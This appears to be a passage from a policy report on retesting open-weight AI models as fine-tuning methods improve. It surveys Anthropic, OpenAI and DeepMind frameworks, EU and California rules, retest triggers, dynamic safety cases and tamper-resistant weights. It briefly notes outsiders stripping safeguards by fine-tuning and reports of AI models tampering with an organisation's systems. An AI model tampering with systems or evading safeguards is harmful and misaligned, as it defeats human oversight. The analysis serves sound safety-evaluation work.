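A sceptic might object that we can't use past rates of improvement to set a safety margin. Those rates describe improvements to familiar methods and perhaps a few surprises, but a new kind of method has no track record. On this view, a tenfold margin only looks scientific, because nobody can say why it should be ten instead of a thousand.

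*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* acknowledges this limit even for its large dataset. A new class of training recipe could raise the best attainable scores without more pre-training compute. The researchers would notice when too many new models exceeded the old curve, and would then fit a new one. This is a good way to detect a failed forecast, but it works only after somebody has used the new recipe.

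Even unknown methods have some limits. If GPT-2 can't be made as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, then upper-bound claims about at least some very weak models will hold despite any plausible advance. For a capable model near a threshold, repeated sampling and tests of component skills can give some warning of later gains, but not a reliable limit.

The objection is therefore right about the probability of an unprecedented advance, but it doesn't make margins useless. A margin can cover ordinary improvement, which is likely, and a bound with no margin would probably fail even without a breakthrough. But the developer can't honestly present that margin as protection against every future method. It should state separately that the claim assumes no new kind of method will appear, and name the kinds it has considered.

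A developer that plans to publish its weights has to decide beforehand whether the consequences would be acceptable if that assumption failed, because it can't settle that question by calculating a safety margin.

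## When to repeat the evaluation, and what a new result can change

Fine-tuning the same model again with newer methods is the most direct way to check a developer's forecast of how long its safety margin will last. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began with rules that called for new tests as methods improved, but all three have since loosened or dropped those rules.

### How Anthropic's schedule changed

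Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests every three months and each time effective compute rose fourfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power. It has risen fourfold if a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute. Outsiders' discoveries can't trigger the fourfold condition for a model that has finished training, so only the three-month rule could require new tests of a released model.

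The three-month rule proved hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In October 2024 it doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality in their testing.

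That trade seems reasonable. Rushed tests tend to give low scores, which a safe model would also get, so running them often could make a false upper-bound claim look well confirmed.

Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, kept the six-month rule and applied it to both existing and new models. It required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted this in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much the methods had improved. It aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. The employee in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment at any time.

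Anthropic has no such rule in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It does not have to publish one when a better fine-tuning method is published elsewhere.

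Each of Anthropic's risk reports has to include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the company doesn't promise new results for older models and expects to analyse similar models together. The misalignment chapter of its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section of about a page on models other than the two main ones.

Regular reports can still correct earlier conclusions. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for a group of risks that includes AI models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (SC Media, 2026) attributes the change to recent security incidents involving Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic also downgraded one of its verdicts from February. The same report disclosed that filters against bioweapons misuse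 had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

A company can find incidents and lapses like these in its own records, but someone has to try a new fine-tuning method on an old model to learn its effect.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI instead treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". OpenAI thus acknowledges that later techniques can reveal more capability, but it decides for itself when to reassess.

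Under OpenAI's framework, some of the company's own changes can trigger a new review, including publishing an existing model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The framework's examples don't include a discovery by somebody else. The rules may soon change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

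In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning and every sixfold rise in effective compute. By February 2025 it promised only to test its most powerful models regularly. It kept the useful idea of setting an alert level low enough to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. If progress speeds up, it can adjust the alert level or test more often.

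The EU's code of practice comes closest to a rule about evaluations that become outdated. Developers that sign it must report on each model the code covers and state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering the risk acceptable would no longer hold. They must update the report if something seriously undermines those reasons. The code's examples include further post-training and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. A public fine-tuning method that beat the evaluator's best score would be one such development.

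The code also requires an update every six months for a company's most capable models, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that an identical file has identical capabilities, even though people can now get much more out of it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework that explains how it applies the European rules (OpenAI, 2026). According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reassess at least every six months whether these reports need updating, and to revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities.

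California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It doesn't require them to retest an unchanged model when outsiders develop better methods. GovAI notes that the laws in California, New York and the EU built on company frameworks. If companies drop their rules for retesting old models, legislators may have less to copy.

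### Fixed dates or events

A fixed schedule is easy to audit, but it can leave a failed claim in place for months. If a developer tests every six months and each test takes one month, the developer will learn about a new method's effects four months after publication on average, and seven months at worst. Testing every three months reduces the average to two and a half months and the worst case to four.

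Suppose a developer had finished testing an open-weight model on 1 January 2025. Later that month, DeepSeek published R1, along with older models that had improved greatly after being trained on R1's reasoning. On a six-month schedule, the developer would have gotten a new result around the start of August, more than six months after it was publicly clear that the old methods were out of date.

The alternative is to test when something happens that could break the claim. Here are four such events, with the cheapest useful response to each:

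| Event | Who could watch for it | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a new kind of training method | Researchers at the developer or a government institute | Try it on a small scale, then in full if it works | From a few dollars for a small trial to the full original budget |
| A public version of the model beats the evaluator's score | Hosting sites and independent testers | Run the evaluator's tests on that version | Running the model, with no new training |
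| A much stronger teacher model becomes available | Anyone who follows open-weight releases | Generate new examples and repeat the supervised fine-tuning | Writing the data and one training run |
| The price of a training run falls tenfold | Anyone who tracks rental prices and published costs | Check what ten times the original amount of training would do | Nothing, if the evaluator already tested that |

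The last row suggests an inexpensive precaution. If an evaluator claims that nobody with $1 million can cross a threshold, it should also record the results at $100,000 and, if it can afford to, $10 million. When prices fall tenfold, it can use the $10 million result to see what $1 million will buy.

A new kind of method is harder to recognise. DeepSeek published the algorithm behind R1 eleven months before the model, and OpenAI previewed o1 in between. Repeating the evaluation when such an algorithm is published would also mean repeating it for many papers that came to nothing. Waiting for R1 would have delayed the repeat until outsiders already had the method and the models it produced. The o1 preview seems the best trigger, because it made the gains clear.

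A public version that beats the old score is much clearer evidence, because it proves that the claim has failed. But this evidence arrives last, and it doesn't cover versions that people keep private. The watcher usually has to run the tests, because someone who retrains a model to write better software won't normally publish its scores on biology or cyberattack proxies. The watcher should use a private test, since public questions may have leaked.

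Retesting whenever a stronger teacher appears would mean a new test every few months. The OpenThoughts experiments also showed that a teacher with lower scores can produce better students than a higher-scoring one. A sensible rule would be to try several new teachers at each scheduled test, and to test early only when a newly downloadable model is far better at the relevant proxy tasks than any teacher the evaluator used.

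Retests triggered by events, such as the publication of a new fine-tuning method, work best alongside a fixed date for the next evaluation. Someone watching for new methods may miss an important paper, and several small improvements can add up to a large gain even if none of them seems worth a new test. Six months is a reasonable maximum interval for a capable open-weight model near a threshold, but the interval could be longer for a weak model far below it.

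Somebody also has to keep watching the model for years. A developer may lose interest in a model after replacing it, or go out of business, so before publishing the weights it should name who will watch the model and set aside money for the tests.

### Making a repeat cheaper

A developer that repeats a $1 million full test every six months for five years would spend $10 million on one model. That is more than twice the illustrative $4 million computing cost of gpt-oss-120b's original training. Few developers would agree to that, and most of the spending would be unnecessary.

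The evaluator only has to try training plans that have become available since the last evaluation, because its earlier scores remain valid lower bounds. The new best score is the higher of the old one and the best result from the new plans. The evaluator should also rerun one old plan to check whether a change in the testing software caused any apparent improvement.

OpenAI already divides its evaluations into two levels. It first runs quick automated tests, having decided beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. Slower investigations, such as expert testing or laboratory studies, then check that finding. For an old model, an evaluator could run the automated tests on new public versions every month and begin a slower investigation only when a score comes close to the threshold.

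A small private test set is enough for this purpose if the evaluator is looking for large gains. Suppose a model scores about 40% on 100 tasks. Treating two rounds of testing as independent, the difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.14.

With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 7 points. Using the same tasks both times usually reduces it further. A set of 100 tasks would detect a jump like those that followed R1 but could miss several years of small improvements. The evaluator must keep the questions secret and replace the set once models solve nearly all of them.

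The 2026 study that tracked the best scores of thousands of post-trained models also introduced a way to update its capability curves without testing every new model. Testing only the most informative models recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation budget. This lowers the cost of testing models that other people have already trained, but not the cost of trying a new fine-tuning method.

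Small trials can help decide which new methods deserve a full run. An evaluator could test a method on gpt-oss-20b before using much more compute on gpt-oss-120b, or try low-rank adaptation before full fine-tuning. A success would justify the larger run, but a failure would be weaker evidence because the smaller model may lack skills that the larger one has.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

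A new test is useful only if somebody connects its result to the decision it was meant to support. A safety case for a model may run to hundreds of pages, and a new paper on distillation may affect only one of its assumptions.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed writing the safety case in a structured form that software can check for consistency, and linking its claims to measurable safety performance indicators. When an indicator passes its limit, the system flags the claim linked to it and any other claims that depend on that one. People then decide whether to revise the argument, add safeguards or change the deployment. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a template for a cyberattack safety case.

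For an upper-bound claim about a model's hacking skills, a developer could use indicators like these:

- No public version of the model scores above 50% on the private test set.
- No downloadable teacher scores more than 10 points above the best one used in the evaluation.
- Training on the scale of the evaluator's largest run still costs more than $1 million.

If the second indicator fails, the developer's evidence about how well apprentices perform without AI remains valid. But its claim to have elicited the model's best performance now needs checking, as does its conclusion that the model can't lift a novice to apprentice level. The developer can run one new distillation experiment without changing the rest of the case.

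The limits have to be set before a model is released, because afterward the company can always decide that the latest development isn't serious enough. An automatic system checks only for what its designers thought of, so it may miss a new kind of method.

OpenAI has started to move towards regular safety arguments, although during training rather than after release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as a goal and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A case that developers update during training would be a good starting point for one they keep updating after release.

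### What a developer can do after a bad result

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could respond to a new test of a hosted model by blocking some answers, using a weaker model in the dangerous field or making its monitoring more sensitive. If temporary measures weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It could bring the stronger model back once better safeguards were ready.

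A developer can act on changing evidence while it still controls a model's weights, as OpenAI did with Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that the unreleased model might have reached its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold and that OpenAI would need stronger safeguards.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, argues that a company can withdraw a hosted model if people clearly misuse it, and that small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. Withdrawal only helps if the company notices the misuse in time, and it doesn't help after a theft, because the company can't delete the thief's copy of the weights.

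If a developer has released a model's weights, it can withdraw its upper-bound claim but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. It can still ask hosting sites to take down the files, warn governments and likely targets, and keep the next model's weights private.

A developer who publicly announces that a new method makes an old model dangerous also tells attackers which model to retrain and how. A private warning to defenders would be safer at first. Software companies often handle security flaws this way, but they can usually release a fix afterward.

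Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to deploy a model above one of its thresholds, Anthropic had to show that testers with realistic access were highly unlikely to get dangerous help from it consistently. Anthropic noted in a footnote that this might be difficult or impossible if it released the weights, because outsiders could probably remove the safeguards easily by fine-tuning.

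People may want to retrain an open-weight model years after its release. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April 2024, and Tang and colleagues were still using it for new experiments in 2026. The developer's first claim about such a model has to cover that whole period.

### The argument that other models are just as dangerous

Developers often argue that their model adds little risk because people can already download something similar. This marginal-risk argument has some force, since an attacker has no reason to retrain a two-year-old model if a newer one does the job better with less effort. A dangerous ability in an old model may therefore stop being useful to attackers long before the model's files become unavailable.

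A comparison with rival open-weight models changes over time differently from an upper bound. Nobody can recall released weights, so the best alternative available to attackers doesn't normally get worse, and the old model usually matters less as new ones appear. But a new method could help the old model much more than its rivals, for example if the rivals already had extensive reinforcement learning before release. A developer would need to fine-tune the old model and its rivals with the new method to find out. OpenAI didn't fine-tune gpt-oss's rivals even for its original comparison.

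Comparisons with rival hosted models are less likely to stay valid, because developers can add safeguards to those models or withdraw them. An open-weight model of the same ability may then be the easiest way to get dangerous help.

A series of releases can also create a large risk even if each adds only a little. If ten developers in turn publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the best previous one, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but attackers end up with a model that scores 30 points higher than the best one available before the series.

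Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their reliance on this argument. OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system that reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

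These checks are useful, but neither company says how long such a comparison stays valid. Like an upper-bound claim, each comparison should list its date, the rivals tested and the fine-tuning methods used on each.

### Making weights harder to retrain

Researchers have built safeguards meant to make a model's weights resist later fine-tuning, and early tests of some looked promising. Qi and colleagues tested two of them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test could make an apparently strong defence fail. They warned that such evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

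Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training has worked better than earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than the earlier defences had withstood. Filtering did not clearly damage their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in context, for example by a search tool.

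The result is encouraging where attackers are weak, but a determined attacker could use more data. Yang and colleagues generated 455 million tokens from a small set of harmless texts. A developer who relies on filtering therefore also has to consider how much it will cost outsiders to generate such data and train on it in a few years.

Filtering is also better suited to removing facts than general skills. A developer can remove specialist biology papers without making the model much worse at ordinary work, but can't easily remove programming, planning or the ability to use tools, because customers want them. Filtering is least effective for these general skills, which have had the largest recent gains from fine-tuning and may be where old models improve most.

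For both kinds of safeguard, the developer still claims that no affordable training plan will raise the score past a certain level. The starting score may be lower, which gives the claim more margin, but the developer needs to test the claim again when fine-tuning methods change.

### Releasing weights later and preparing defenders

A developer can also offer a model through a hosted service first and publish its weights a year later. During that year, the developer can retest the model with new methods and cancel the release of the weights if the results are bad. Waiting also shortens the period for which an upper-bound claim made at release must hold. If a model will interest attackers for five years after it first appears, a claim made one year in must hold for only four years.

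This only helps if the developer tests again just before publishing the weights. OpenAI's framework allows for such a review, since it lists releasing weights as a change that can make an earlier report inapplicable. A developer that has already announced a release date may find it hard to cancel the release, so it should decide in advance which results would lead it to do so.

Staged release delays researchers and companies that need the weights for legitimate work. It also achieves less if a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a model is clearly ahead of other open-weight models and close to a threshold. If it is neither, a year's delay may prevent very little harm.

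Society can use the same time to prepare. Software companies can find and fix flaws before attackers have better tools, and laboratories that sell DNA can improve their checks on orders. Anthropic's version 3.4 includes a plan to identify the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons, propose ways to detect and respond to them early, and share these with policymakers.

Repeating the evaluation of an open-weight model is worthwhile even though the developer can't withdraw the model, because it can give defenders earlier warning. If the model's score on hacking tasks rises from 40% to 55% in a year and the danger threshold is 60%, defenders have an urgent reason to act. They would have much less warning if everyone still relied on the 40% score from the release date.
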